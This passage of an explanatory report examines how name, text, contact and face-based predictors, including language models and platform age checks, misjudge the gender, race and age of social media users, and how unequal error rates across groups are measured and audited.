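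An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a sample has 400 White men, 400 White women, 100 Asian men and 100 Asian women, and a 90% cut-off keeps 95%, 90%, 75% and 60% of these groups, respectively. Of the 875 people who remain, 60 are Asian women, so their share falls from 10% to about 7%. Reported accuracy also rises, as it does in any test that drops unclear cases.

A strict cut-off doesn't make the remaining errors equal across groups either. Lockhart and colleagues repeated their analysis with a cut-off of 99% and still found large differences. Researchers who only need to count the people in each group can avoid a cut-off by adding up the probabilities, provided that the reference list matches the users.

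### What changes on social media

None of these studies measured errors among social media users. They sampled scholars, voters and transit riders, most of whom probably gave their real names. Social media users can display a nickname, a joke or someone else's name. Lockhart and colleagues expect such names to make errors more common and less predictable.

Many users will get no prediction. In the food-poisoning study, the first-name look-up could not label nearly one in three Twitter users. A name tool cannot classify a user who displays "slow marathons" instead of "Jing Miller". Nicknames can be worse than missing names because the tool may return a wrong answer instead of none. If most people registered as Sam at birth are boys, a tool based on birth records will label a Samantha who calls herself Sam as a man.

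Race predictions are also less accurate because outside researchers rarely know where a user lives. Without her county, Mary Johnson's most likely race changes from Black to White, as it would for every other Black Johnson in Essex County. Platforms may have better location data, and Greengard and Gelman note that Meta announced a BISG-based system to reduce racial bias in ad delivery. But *ℓBISG* (2026) points out that few settings have the surname and location tables that BISG requires, so BISG cannot cover a platform's users worldwide.

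Some errors could be smaller on social media. Users can write their names in Chinese characters, which preserve gender information for a tool that can read them. A married woman can display her maiden name even if her voter record lists her married name. According to Abdelhalim and colleagues, genderize.io takes its records mainly from public social media accounts, so its list may fit users who show their real first names better than a list of American baby names would.

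When social media users display their real names, predictions fail for the same reasons as they do on scientific papers. "Zhang Wei" is just as ambiguous in a profile, and Miller is no more informative about Jing's race. However, the exact error rates do not transfer to social media. Lockhart and colleagues expect rates for specific groups, such as Chinese women, to be more stable across populations than the overall rate, which depends on how many people from each group are present. Even the group rates do not apply to users who display only a nickname or a handle, because they assume a real name.

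## Predictions from posts, profiles and contacts

Jing Miller's name is a poor guide to her gender and suggests the wrong race, so a program might use her posts and contacts instead. These cues also exist for users who display only a nickname, but they work well only for people who write and socialise like most of their group.

### From words to a score

The simplest text predictors are weighted word lists. In training, the program gives each word a positive weight if women used it more and a negative weight if men did. To score a new user, it multiplies each weight by how often the user writes the word and adds the results to a starting value. Logistic regression, a common version of this method, turns the total *s* into a probability:

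1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The table shows an invented calculation for Jing, using groups of words instead of single ones.

| Words in Jing's posts | Uses per 1,000 words | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family words, such as "mom" and "kids" | 4 | +0.30 | +1.2 |
| Emoticons and abbreviations, such as "lol" | 10 | +0.05 | +0.5 |
| Numbers, such as race times | 13 | −0.10 | −1.3 |
| Starting value | | | −0.2 |
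| Total | | | +0.2 |

A total of 0.2 gives a 55% probability that Jing is a woman. The race times she posts lower the total by more than her mentions of her children raise it. If she wrote 8 numbers per 1,000 words instead of 13, the probability would be 67%.

In *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012) used logistic regression to predict gender from the 10,000 most frequent words in 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 US users. The model was right for 88% of users not included in its training data, compared with 56% for always answering "man". The researchers took the users' genders from their first names, so the 88% measures agreement with a name's usual gender. Other word lists did about as well, including one described by Phillips and colleagues that was right about gender for 90% of Twitter users and missed the ages of Facebook users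 by 3.4 years on average.

A large language model doesn't need such a list. It processes words in context, so it can distinguish "my husband" from "her husband". But unless a user states their gender, age or race, the model too has to rely on associations between groups and ways of writing.

### Why typical users are easier to classify

Most of these associations are weak. In the study by Bamman and colleagues, names of people, teams, companies and products made up 2.5% of men's words and 1.9% of women's. If every man and woman wrote at exactly these rates, with the names scattered at random, a program that only counted names would correctly identify the gender of about 73% of users from 1,000 words each. With 10,000 words each, it would be right for about 97%, because chance variation matters less in longer texts.

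People don't all use names at their gender's average rate. When Bamman and colleagues grouped users by vocabulary alone, the users in one cluster wrote mostly about sport, and 89% of them were men. Names made up 3.8% of the cluster's words, and the women used them about as often as the men. If a program predicts gender by counting names, a longer text from a woman who writes this way would only raise its estimated probability that she is a man.

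Other clusters reversed the average pattern. Women overall used fewer dictionary words than men, but the cluster with the highest share of women (90%) used more than the average man. Its most distinctive words included "hubs", short for husband, and "recipe", and the researchers suspect that its members were older. Another cluster was 74% men and used features of African-American English. Emoticons and unpronounceable abbreviations made up 6.0% of its words, compared with 4.3% for women overall and 3.0% for men. A predictor that relied on this rate would misclassify many of these men as women, and so make more mistakes about Black men than about White men, even if it wasn't built to predict race.

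Some apparent gender differences in style are differences in subject or genre. Bamman and colleagues cite a study of blogs by Herring and Paolillo, in which women and men seemed to use different kinds of words. Women had written more of the diaries, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared blogs of the same genre, either diaries or link collections. A predictor trained on all the blogs would tend to label a man who kept a diary as a woman.

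Age predictors have the same problem with topics. Pagan and colleagues found that posts about news and social issues made up 15% of posts by X users aged 18 to 24 and 49% of posts by those aged 65 and over. Suppose a program uses only a post's topic to choose between these two age groups, which are equally large. The most accurate rule is to label news posts "65 and over" and all others "18 to 24". This rule misclassifies 15% of the younger users' posts and 51% of the older users' posts.

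More capable models can also misjudge a writer's age because of style. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* asked six language models to match three exam answers about happiness to a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The boy's answer was formal and cautious. Claude Fable 5 matched it to him in 33 of 36 trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 20 of 40 and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42. When the models had to estimate his age without a list of options, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but it came close in only a third of its trials.

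Letting the models decline to answer when unsure would not have prevented most of these mistakes, because DeepSeek V4 reported an average confidence of 88%. Reminding the models that writers adapt their style to their readers helped two of the better ones but had no detectable effect on the three weakest. However, the test used only three texts, which the researcher chose because they defied expectations.

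The amount of text a model needs may also differ between groups. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested the language model Llama 3.3 on increasingly long portions of people's conversations with a chatbot, with explicit statements about identity removed. On average, the model needed 21% of a man's history to settle on the correct gender and 37% of a woman's. Chatbot conversations differ from public posts, but if the same is true on social media, then among people who post little, a predictor will misgender women more often than men.

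### What contacts reveal

People tend to associate with others like themselves, a pattern called homophily, so a user's contacts can also help predict the user's traits. Bamman and colleagues counted two users as connected if each had addressed the other in a tweet, at least two weeks apart. Of these connections, 63% joined users of the same gender, compared with about 51% if users had paired at random. Predicting gender from contacts alone was 63% accurate. Once the program had 1,000 words from each user, adding contacts no longer improved its predictions.

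Contacts seem more useful for age. Phillips and colleagues cite a study of the social network Pokec that started with the ages of only 5% of users and estimated the rest from their friends' ages, with an average error of about four years.

Contacts also help to explain whose gender a text predictor gets wrong. Among the tenth of women whose language Bamman and colleagues' model rated most typical of women, 77% of contacts were women, compared with 40% among the least typical tenth. For men, the share of male contacts fell from 78% in the most typical tenth to 49% in the least typical.

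The review by Phillips and colleagues reports a much larger effect. In its account, a program predicted gender correctly for 94% of people who mostly associate with their own gender, but for only 47% of those who associate with the other. These figures come from Filippova's *User Demographics and Language in an Implicit Social Network*, which analysed comments by YouTube users who had stated their gender in their profiles. The review's numbers are accurate, but its description of the two groups is misleading.

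Filippova had no data on friendships. For each user, the study averaged the gender mix of the other people who had commented on the same videos, whether or not the user had ever interacted with them. Men outnumbered women by more than two to one, so Filippova counted a user's surroundings as female if women made up at least a third of the mix. A man could therefore fall into the "opposite gender" group even if the mix was mostly male.

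| Users | Number | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | All labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender matches surroundings | 557,000 | 87% | 96% | 94% |
| Gender differs from surroundings | 62,000 | 39% | 56% | 47% |
| All | 619,000 | 78% | 94% | 89% |

The mismatch affected 19% of women and 6% of men, and slightly more than half of the women whom the program misgendered had it. Among users who matched their surroundings, women's error rate was still about three times men's. Most of the training users were men, which would have made the program more likely to label doubtful cases "man".

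Filippova argues that people pick up the language of those around them. The evidence is that a version of the program that predicted the gender of the people around a user was right 91% of the time, compared with 89% for the user's own gender. But shared interests could produce the same result. A woman who comments on football videos will appear among men and write about football, even if she doesn't copy their language.

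False profiles could also explain part of the gap. If a man's profile lists him as a woman, his language and surroundings will probably both be typical of men. He is then placed in the mismatched group, and the test counts a correct prediction as an error. If 1% of the 619,000 profiles stated the wrong gender and nine in ten of those were in the mismatched group, they would make up about 9% of it, and the true accuracy for that group could be several points higher than 47%.

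Removing possible false profiles from the training data made the predictor worse for untypical users. When Filippova retrained it without anyone whose stated gender differed from that of their surroundings, accuracy for such users fell from 47% to 37%, while overall accuracy fell only from 89% to 88%. The filter had removed many of the program's examples of how untypical women and men write.

The error gap also grew with age. Among teenagers, the program correctly identified 87% of women and 90% of men, but among users over 30 it identified 62% of women and 94% of men. Filippova suggests that older users mix more with the other gender and so write in less gendered ways. Women also made up 42% of the teenagers but only 21% of the users over 30, which favoured the answer "man" in unclear cases.

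### Groups leave different signals

A predictor can use only what people choose to share. Wood-Doughty, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *How Does Twitter User Behavior Vary Across Demographic Groups?*, point out that a name-based predictor would make more errors on a group that often uses nicknames, and that a study based on profile pictures would under-represent a group whose members rarely post photos of themselves. Both examples are hypothetical. The researchers did not measure nickname use, and they recorded whether each user had replaced the default profile picture but not whether the new one showed a face.

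One study predicted the race and gender of a million Twitter users from their names, tweets and the accounts they followed, and found large differences between groups in other signals. Of the users labelled Asian, 91% listed a time zone and 85% had written a bio, compared with 15% and 74% of those labelled White.

These comparisons are partly circular. Only two of the four predictors could label a user Asian, and only if the user followed particular accounts or used particular words. An Asian user who shared little would probably have received another label, most likely White. The users labelled Asian may therefore share more than other Asian users.

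All four gender predictors agreed for only 2% of users. Of these users, 19% had shared their location in a tweet, compared with 8% of the full sample, and 86% had created their accounts before October 2014, compared with half. Wood-Doughty and colleagues conclude that people who share more are easier to classify but give a biased picture of how others behave. A researcher who keeps only users on whom several predictors agree will mostly study long-time users who reveal a lot about themselves.

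Newer models still depend on what users share. *Polarization by Default* labelled an author only if two language models agreed. Gender was "unknown" for 14% of authors and minority status for 48%. The models labelled 5% of authors as belonging to a minority. Even if every label was correct, the true share could be between 5% and 53%, depending on how many of the "unknown" authors belonged to a minority.

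### GPT-5 on whole profiles

The table shows the results of every step in Yang and colleagues' test of GPT-5, including those left out of the summary at the start of this report.

| Information given to the model | Gender | Race | Age, six bands | All three | Mean absolute error, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username and display name | 94% | 69% | 35% | 23% | 10.0 years |
| + bio | 94% | 72% | 44% | 30% | 8.6 years |
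| + one post | 95% | 77% | 51% | 40% | 7.1 years |
| + two more posts | 97% | 80% | 52% | 41% | 6.9 years |
| + profile photo | 98% | 85% | 58% | 49% | 5.5 years |

Age predictions improved most, because bios mention things like college, children and retirement. The first post raised age accuracy by seven points, but the next two together added only one. Names already revealed most users' gender, so the rest of the profile corrected the gender prediction for only about ten people.

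The test probably makes names and photos look more informative than they are. The annotators relied partly on first names and selfies to label gender, and mainly on selfies to label race, so any mistakes they shared with the model counted as correct predictions. The team had also excluded unclear profiles. It switched to GPT-4o for the last row.

The sample is also too small to compare groups reliably. It includes only 28 Asian users, and 23 of the 60 combinations of age band, gender and race contain at most two people. One mistake about a woman over 65 who is Asian, Black or Hispanic would halve the measured accuracy for her group. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the number of profiles annotators labelled, 120 in one place and 263 in another.

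On the same users, M3 was right about gender for 94%, compared with 98% for GPT-5 with the same inputs. M3 chose the correct age band out of three for 51% of the users. Always answering "40 or over" might have been just as accurate, because between 40% and 61% of the users were in that band. But M3's macro-F1 for age was 0.49, about twice what a constant answer could achieve, so it did distinguish between the age groups.

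### Models that look up the profile themselves

A language model with web access can find a profile on its own. Alizadeh and colleagues gave such models only a username and asked for the person's gender, age, political orientation and social class. The table compares the results for the 1,384 survey participants and the 27 surviving artificial accounts.

| | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, artificial accounts | 93% | 93% |
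| Gender, survey participants | 79% | 78% |
| Age, artificial accounts | 31% | 45% |
| Age, survey participants | 90% | 72% |

Both models identified gender better on the artificial accounts, although these were new. GPT-4o had written their posts to reflect an assigned gender and age, so the accounts were typical by design. The posts for one older man mentioned his grandson and orthopaedic shoes. Real people are less consistent, which may explain the lower scores on real accounts.

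The age results were the opposite, probably because of the age bands. The researchers created equal numbers of artificial accounts for children, youths, adults and seniors. Most of the survey participants were probably in the adult band, which ran from 25 to 64, so a model could have scored well by labeling nearly everyone an adult. The participants also reported their ages in 2018. Someone who was 20 then was about 27 by the time of the test, and unless the researchers updated the ages, a model that labeled that person an adult would have been marked wrong.

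The models may have relied heavily on names. They predicted gender about as accurately for suspended accounts, which showed only a name and a profile picture, as for the others. A third model, Llama-3-8B-Web, labeled none of the artificial accounts as female.

Small changes to the question greatly affected accuracy. The team tried three wordings, each with either the username or a link to the profile. On the survey participants, accuracy for gender ranged from 59% to 79% for o3 and from 60% to 78% for GPT-4o. The results in the table come from a combination that did well overall, which the team chose after seeing how each one performed on the same accounts, so a different wording could give much worse predictions.

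With that wording, o3 and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate about gender, but o3 had the larger gap in accuracy between women and men. A researcher who chose between them by overall accuracy would have had no reason to avoid o3. These results may not hold for newer models. The 2026 tests described above used exam answers, single posts or chatbot conversations, so they don't show whether current models have similar gaps when they read whole profiles.

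## Photos and age checks on platforms

Names and posts rarely reveal whether a user is 15 or 17, so platforms that enforce a minimum age also predict age from face photos and activity on the service. A wrong prediction in an age check can lock out an adult or admit a child, whereas in a research study it distorts an estimate.

### From a face to an age

A facial age estimation program first finds the face in an image, then crops and aligns it. A neural network converts the pixels into features that reflect traits such as skin texture and bone structure. A model trained on photos of people of known age then turns the features into a probability for each age or, as Educated Guesswork's *Understanding age assurance accuracy* explains, into a single estimate. If the probabilities are 30% for age 17, 40% for 18 and 30% for 22, the program might return 18, the most likely age, or 18.9, the average.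 A gender predictor works similarly but returns a gender score instead of an age.

In a test shown in the same blog post, several algorithms' estimates of one 58-year-old's age varied substantially during a 60-second video. Because estimates can vary like this, children who fail a check have a reason to try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 41% of children would pass within five attempts. The real figure would be lower because a face that looks young in one frame usually looks young in the next.

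Skin tone affects photo-based age checks partly because dark skin reflects less light. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) explains that this reduces the image's contrast and gives the model less detail. Poor lighting, which users can improve, makes this worse. The other cause is training data with too few dark-skinned faces, which only the developer can fix. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study*, a UK government report, also traces bias by gender and ethnicity to gaps in the data.

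Photos of children with a verified date of birth are especially hard to collect. In the Australian trial, run by the Age Check Certification Scheme, the mean absolute error was 3.3 years for ages 10 to 12 and 2.2 years for ages 16 and 17. It was 3.8 years for ages 21 to 30, though the trial tested far fewer people of that age.

### The models inside TikTok and Instagram

In *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024) found and tested the image models that TikTok and Instagram run on users' phones. TikTok's model ran whenever the camera was on, even if the user had not chosen a filter. For each face, it predicted an age and a gender score called "boy_prob", which was near 1 for a male face and near 0 for a female one. The app saved the results in an encrypted file on the phone.

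To test the model, the researchers put a phone in front of a screen in a dark room. They displayed photos from FairFace, a public collection of faces labelled by age band, sex and seven racial groups, and intercepted the TikTok app's predictions. They kept the 44,903 photos in which the app detected exactly one face.

The model greatly overestimated the ages of young children. For those aged 0 to 2, the median prediction was 13, so about half of them would have passed as old enough for an account. The predictions were much more accurate for people around 40. This pattern resembles the pull towards the average described earlier, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

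In the younger age groups, the model also predicted age more accurately for Asian faces than for others, but the differences between races shrank with age. Its gender scores were least certain for Black people of both sexes and most certain for East and Southeast Asian people.

West and colleagues compared distributions of scores but did not report an error rate for each group, which matters because an uncertain score can still lead to the right label. Discarding photos in which TikTok found no face could also have hidden that it detected faces less often in some groups, such as people with dark skin.

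When a user selected a photo for a Reel, a short video, Instagram's model scored it for 512 "concepts", such as "child", "beard" and "eyeglasses", before the user had posted anything. The model did not predict an age in years. West and colleagues tested the facial concepts on AI-generated faces from eight demographic groups. The table shows how often the model would give a higher score to a random face with the feature than to a random face without it. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

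| Feature | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses, men | 80% | 86% | 86% | 94% |
| Eyeglasses, women | 78% | 89% | 91% | 92% |
| Sunglasses, men | 95% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Sunglasses, women | 92% | 92% | 82% | 94% |
| Beard, men | 68% | 74% | 79% | 82% |

White people had the highest score in every row. On real photos from FairFace, the "child" scores were higher for younger faces, as they should be, but they differed by ethnicity in every age group except the over-70s. The model had also learned some irrelevant associations. For faces on a plain grey background, the average score for "great wall of china" was highest for Asian women. The AI-generated faces may reflect stereotypes, so results based on them are weaker evidence than tests on real people.

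The researchers did not find out how either app used its predictions, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Popular social media apps use AI to analyze photos on your phone* reports no evidence that Instagram's results left the phone. The study therefore doesn't show that these errors affected anyone's account. TikTok did disclose in its privacy policy that it inferred users' age and gender, and its chief executive told the US Congress in 2023 that TikTok compared users' stated ages with their videos. The team later re-examined Instagram and found a new model with more than 1,500 concepts, so the figures above describe an outdated version.

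### Judging age by face or by activity

Facial age estimation requires the user to take a selfie or a short video. Age inference uses information the platform already has, such as contacts, posts and viewing history. A platform can run age inference on every account without asking, and then request a selfie or an identity document only from users whose age is in doubt.

The largest platforms have adopted methods that estimate age from users' faces and from their activity. In 2022, Instagram began using facial age estimation by Yoti, a British company, for some users who tried to change their recorded age from under 18 to over 18. Its owner, Meta, also described a model that infers whether users are adults, partly from birthday messages. YouTube started inferring ages in the United States in August 2025 from users' searches, the kinds of videos they watched and the age of their accounts.

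In January 2026, TikTok announced a system for Europe that uses profile details, videos and behaviour to look for children under 13. Moderators review the accounts it flags, and users can appeal with a credit card, an identity document or a facial check by Yoti. The YouTube and TikTok announcements described these methods but gave no error rates by sex, race or country.

Inferring age from account activity avoids the direct effects of skin tone and lighting, but it fails for people whose activity is unusual for their age. If a mother lets her son watch cartoons on her account, the platform may classify her as a child. It could also classify a 15-year-old who follows politics as an adult. New accounts have little activity to analyse, and training on false sign-up ages can make the model less accurate. Without published error rates for each group, outsiders cannot tell whether age inference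 is fairer than facial age estimation.

Facial age estimation companies disclose more. According to Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline*, Yoti reported in 2025 that its mean absolute error was 1.1 years for ages 13 to 17 and 2.1 years for ages 18 to 24. It also published some results by skin tone. These results come from the company's own tests, and there can be large differences between groups at an age limit even when the average error is small.

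### How an age limit turns years into rejections

Suppose a platform admits people whose estimated age is at least 16. The errors follow a normal distribution, with a mean absolute error of 3 years and no tendency to guess too high or too low. The standard deviation of a normal distribution is about 1.25 times its mean absolute error, or 3.76 years here. The share of people judged too young is

Φ((age limit − true age − *b*) / standard deviation)

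where *b* is the average error, negative if the program guesses too low, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. For a 20-year-old, the value is (16 − 20) / 3.76, or −1.06, so the program wrongly rejects about 14% of people that age. If it judges members of one group a year too young on average, the value is −0.80 and the figure rises to 21%.

The same shift has the opposite effect on children. The table shows how many people of each age the platform would admit.

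| True age | No average bias | Judged a year too young | Judged a year too old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 14% | 30% |
| 15 | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 17 | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 20 | 86% | 79% | 91% |

When a platform's age check underestimates the ages of people in a group, it wrongly rejects more of the group's adults but wrongly admits fewer of its children. Overestimating their ages has the opposite effect.

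Platforms can admit fewer children by adding a buffer, which means requiring an estimated age above the minimum. If this platform required an estimated age of 19, the share of 15-year-olds admitted would fall from 40% to 14%. But it would reject 40% of 20-year-olds, and 50% of those in the group judged a year too young. Educated Guesswork reports that companies typically use buffers of two to five years. They can offer another check to people whose estimated age falls within the buffer instead of rejecting them.

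Real errors don't follow this pattern. The table shows the average results of six providers' systems in the Australian trial, at an age limit of 16.

| True age | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 38% | – |
| 14 | 59% | – |
| 15 | 73% | – |
| 16 | – | 14% |
| 17 | – | 9% |
| 18 | – | 2% |
| 19 | – | 6% |
| 20 | – | 4% |

The systems rejected far fewer 20-year-olds than in the invented example, but they admitted nearly three quarters of 15-year-olds. Fewer than half of 15-year-olds would have passed if the errors had been as likely to be too low as too high, so the systems tended to overestimate teenagers' ages. The trial excluded two other providers from these averages because they performed consistently badly. Its figures for the youngest eligible users are also uncertain, because the report's text gives rejection rates of 8.5% at age 16 and 2.6% at age 17, which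 are lower than those in its table.

### NIST results by sex and region of birth

The most detailed public comparison comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests companies' algorithms on millions of government photos. The August 2025 update of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 33 algorithms. One test imitates a shop that sells alcohol without further checks to anyone who looks at least 25. The table shows how often five of the algorithms judged 17-year-olds photographed at US immigration offices to be 25 or older.

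| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 001 | 4% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Regula 000 | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Innovatrics 001 | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Yoti 003 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |

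Girls born in East Africa had the highest error rate with three of these algorithms, and Eastern European boys had the lowest with all five. For ages 14 to 17 as a whole, 30 of the 33 algorithms wrongly accepted girls more often than boys. This gap isn't inevitable, since Neurotechnology's algorithm made more mistakes on boys from East Africa than on girls from there. Make-up might explain some of the gap, but NIST did not measure its effect.

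Hanaoka and colleagues warn against using the mean absolute error to judge age checks, because it doesn't show how often an algorithm greatly overestimates someone's age. For people aged 18 to 24 in the same kind of photo, Innovatrics had a mean absolute error of 2.3 years and Idemia 2.6, yet Innovatrics wrongly accepted about four times as many East African girls as Idemia.

The measured error rate also depends on the ages of the people tested. Averaged across sexes and regions, Idemia's algorithm judged 0.1% of 14-year-olds to be at least 25, compared with 2.4% of 17-year-olds. A company could make its product look safer by testing it mostly on younger teenagers.

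Photo quality affects some algorithms more than others. Yoti's error for ages 18 to 24 rose from 3.3 years on the immigration office photos to 4.3 on webcam photos from border crossings, where lighting was often poor and people did not always face the camera. Innovatrics' error rose only from 2.3 to 2.4 years. Groups that take more photos in bad light will therefore have more errors with one product than with another.

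NIST uses region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. Hanaoka and colleagues avoid estimating skin tone from photos because of technical problems, and because algorithms may also respond to features such as the shape of the jaw or nose. The countries listed by NIST (2026) are in East and West Africa, Eastern Europe, and East, South and Southeast Asia. The regional comparison omits people born in Latin America, the Middle East, the United States and Australia, so it cannot show how an algorithm performs on Black Americans or Indigenous Australians.

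Newer algorithms make smaller errors. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* describes an algorithm that the company ROC submitted in early 2026. Its mean absolute error was 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 years for both West African men and South Asian women, the lowest that NIST had recorded for these groups. After another update in May, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that gaps between demographic groups were narrowing among the newest algorithms.

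The May update also included an algorithm called Onfido, which wrongly judged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men to be too young. A tendency to overestimate the age of female faces could explain both this result and the higher error rate for girls. This bias would make age checks more convenient for women but less protective for girls.

NIST's photos are smaller than modern selfies, so its results may exaggerate errors on social media. Educated Guesswork contrasts NIST's mean absolute error of 2.67 years for ages 13 to 17 with the 1.1 years Yoti reported on larger photos. The difference can be even greater at an age limit. Yoti reported that it estimated only 0.7% of 13- to 17-year-olds to be 21 or older, but NIST found that Yoti 003 estimated 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 to be at least 25. The Australian trial, which used live and automated tests, found errors closer to those Yoti reported. None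 of these sources tested a random sample of a platform's users.

### Australia's trial and its 20% rule

The Australian government funded the trial to find out whether age checks could work there. The Age Check Certification Scheme compared skin tones using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify skin by its reaction to sunlight. The scheme merged the scale's six types into three groups.

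| Skin type | Tests | Mean absolute error | Ratio to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (lightest) | 10,665 | 2.55 years | 0.94 |
| 3–4 | 10,107 | 2.60 years | 0.96 |
| 5–6 (darkest) | 2,268 | 3.01 years | 1.11 |

The average error was 18% larger for the darkest skin than for the lightest. The report still found no significant evidence of a systemic disparity, because every group's error was between 0.80 and 1.25 times the average of 2.72 years, which it treated as acceptable. The report describes this range as a 20% limit, but it allows errors up to 25% above the average.

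An international standard for age checks mentions a limit of 1% but does not make clear what the percentage refers to. The Age Check Certification Scheme therefore set the trial's own limit by adapting the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to detect discrimination in hiring and which the Australian Human Rights Commission has cited. On a separate measure of accuracy, the lightest and darkest groups also scored almost the same, at 68.7% and 68.8%.

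Critics argued the trial had played down bias. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the *Guardian* analysed the trial's public data and found lower accuracy for people with Indigenous or Southeast Asian backgrounds. The trial's report had compared skin tones but had not published accuracy by background. Tony Allen, the project's director, replied that the team had helped the journalists understand the data and could not report everything in it. He welcomed the analysis and said the trial had released the data partly to encourage such work.

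The report partly supports the critics. It says that it tested too few First Nations people to draw a firm conclusion about them. It also says that false positives were more common for people with darker skin, and recommends examining wrong admissions and rejections by skin tone.

The 20% rule is weak partly because it compares each group with an average that includes that group, so a larger error also raises the benchmark. If the other two groups' errors stayed the same, the error for the darkest skin could reach 3.67 years, 44% larger than the error for the lightest skin, without breaking the rule.

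A modest difference in average error can cause a much larger difference in rejection rates at an age limit. If errors are normally distributed with no average bias, a check with a mean absolute error of 2.55 years would reject 10.5% of 20-year-olds at a limit of 16. With an error of 3.01 years, the figure for the darkest skin, it would reject 14.5%. Among 25-year-olds, the rate would more than triple, from 0.24% to 0.85%.

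The four-fifths rule's result also depends on what it compares. The rule was designed for the share of applicants an employer hires, where a higher number is better for the group, but the trial applied it to errors, where a higher number is worse. The next table applies the acceptable range to the earlier example, dividing the second group's figure by the first's.

| Measure | No average bias | Judged a year too young | Ratio | Within 0.80–1.25? |
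|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 3.0 years | 3.1 years | 1.04 | Yes |
| 20-year-olds admitted | 86% | 79% | 0.92 | Yes |
| 20-year-olds rejected | 14% | 21% | 1.47 | No |

The program passes on two measures and fails on the third. The last row would also pass if the rule compared each group's rejections with the average of the two groups, as the trial did with errors. The ratios would then be 0.81 and 1.19, although the program rejects one group almost 1.5 times as often as the other.

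The trial's difference in average error between the lightest and darkest skin is probably not due to chance. If individual errors vary by about 2.5 years, which is typical of the trial's tables, the difference is about eight times its standard error. This calculation treats every test as independent, so it overstates the certainty if several systems tested the same faces.

The trial's conclusion therefore goes further than the evidence supports. Average errors were fairly similar across skin-tone groups, but this comparison did not establish that age checks treat the groups equally. The ICO's *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, a report for UK regulators, recommends publishing the standard deviation alongside the mean absolute error, which would give a better idea of how often large errors occur. A platform would also need to know whether its system overestimates or underestimates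 each group's age on average.

### What a wrong result costs

An adult who fails an age check may lose access to friends, news or customers, or have to show an identity document to get it back. A child who wrongly passes may encounter content or strangers that the age limit was supposed to block. Checks can also reject children who are old enough to use the service. At an age limit of 13, the systems in the Australian trial turned away 24% of 13-year-olds and 10% of 14-year-olds.

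Appeals correct only some of these mistakes, because a child who wrongly passes, unlike a rejected adult, usually has no reason to complain. A platform that measured its errors by counting successful appeals would therefore miss nearly all of these children, along with wrongly rejected adults who gave up or were unwilling to share a document.

Document checks work for most adults but exclude those without documents. Educated Guesswork notes that about 9% of US adults have no valid driver's licence, though some of them have a passport. Facial age estimation wrongly rejects mainly people just above the age limit, whereas people of any age may lack a licence. Offering both methods therefore excludes fewer people than requiring a document from everyone.

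Even when people can use documents to prove their age, one group can still be locked out more often than another. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 20-year-olds, and the face check wrongly rejects 144 people in the first group and 212 in the second, as in the earlier example. If 9% of each group has no accepted document, 13 and 19 people remain locked out. If 20% of the second group has no document, 42 of its members are locked out, more than three times as many as in the first group. The Age Check Certification Scheme says that First Nations people, new migrants and younger users are less likely to have official documents, so these groups could face both more wrong rejections and more difficulty correcting them.

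Using age inference first would reduce the number of people affected. If it flagged only 5% of the adults in each group for a face check, about 7 people in the first group and 11 in the second would need a document, assuming the two methods' errors are unrelated. The second group would still be rejected about one and a half times as often as the first. Other fallbacks, such as confirmation by a mobile phone company or a parent, could help people without documents.

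Limits on how many children an age check may wrongly admit do not necessarily protect every group of children. Educated Guesswork lists proposed New York rules that would let age checks wrongly admit at most 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds. These limits vary by age but not by sex or race. With equal numbers of 16-year-old girls and boys, a system could wrongly admit 15% of the girls and 1% of the boys and still meet the 8% limit.

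## How to audit a predictor for unequal errors

A limit on average errors protects a group only if someone measures that group's errors. A fairness audit compares predictions with reliable labels and reports the errors for each group separately, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation. The result depends on many choices, which Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) set out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*.

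An audit of the gender labels on X illustrates these choices. In *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (2025), Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues surveyed about 1,550 X users in November 2023, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey built on a 2021 pilot by Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, in which 109 Twitter users checked the gender on their accounts. In the 2023 survey, participants who did not report giving X their gender looked up the one it had assigned them and said whether it was right.

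### The use, the harm and the groups

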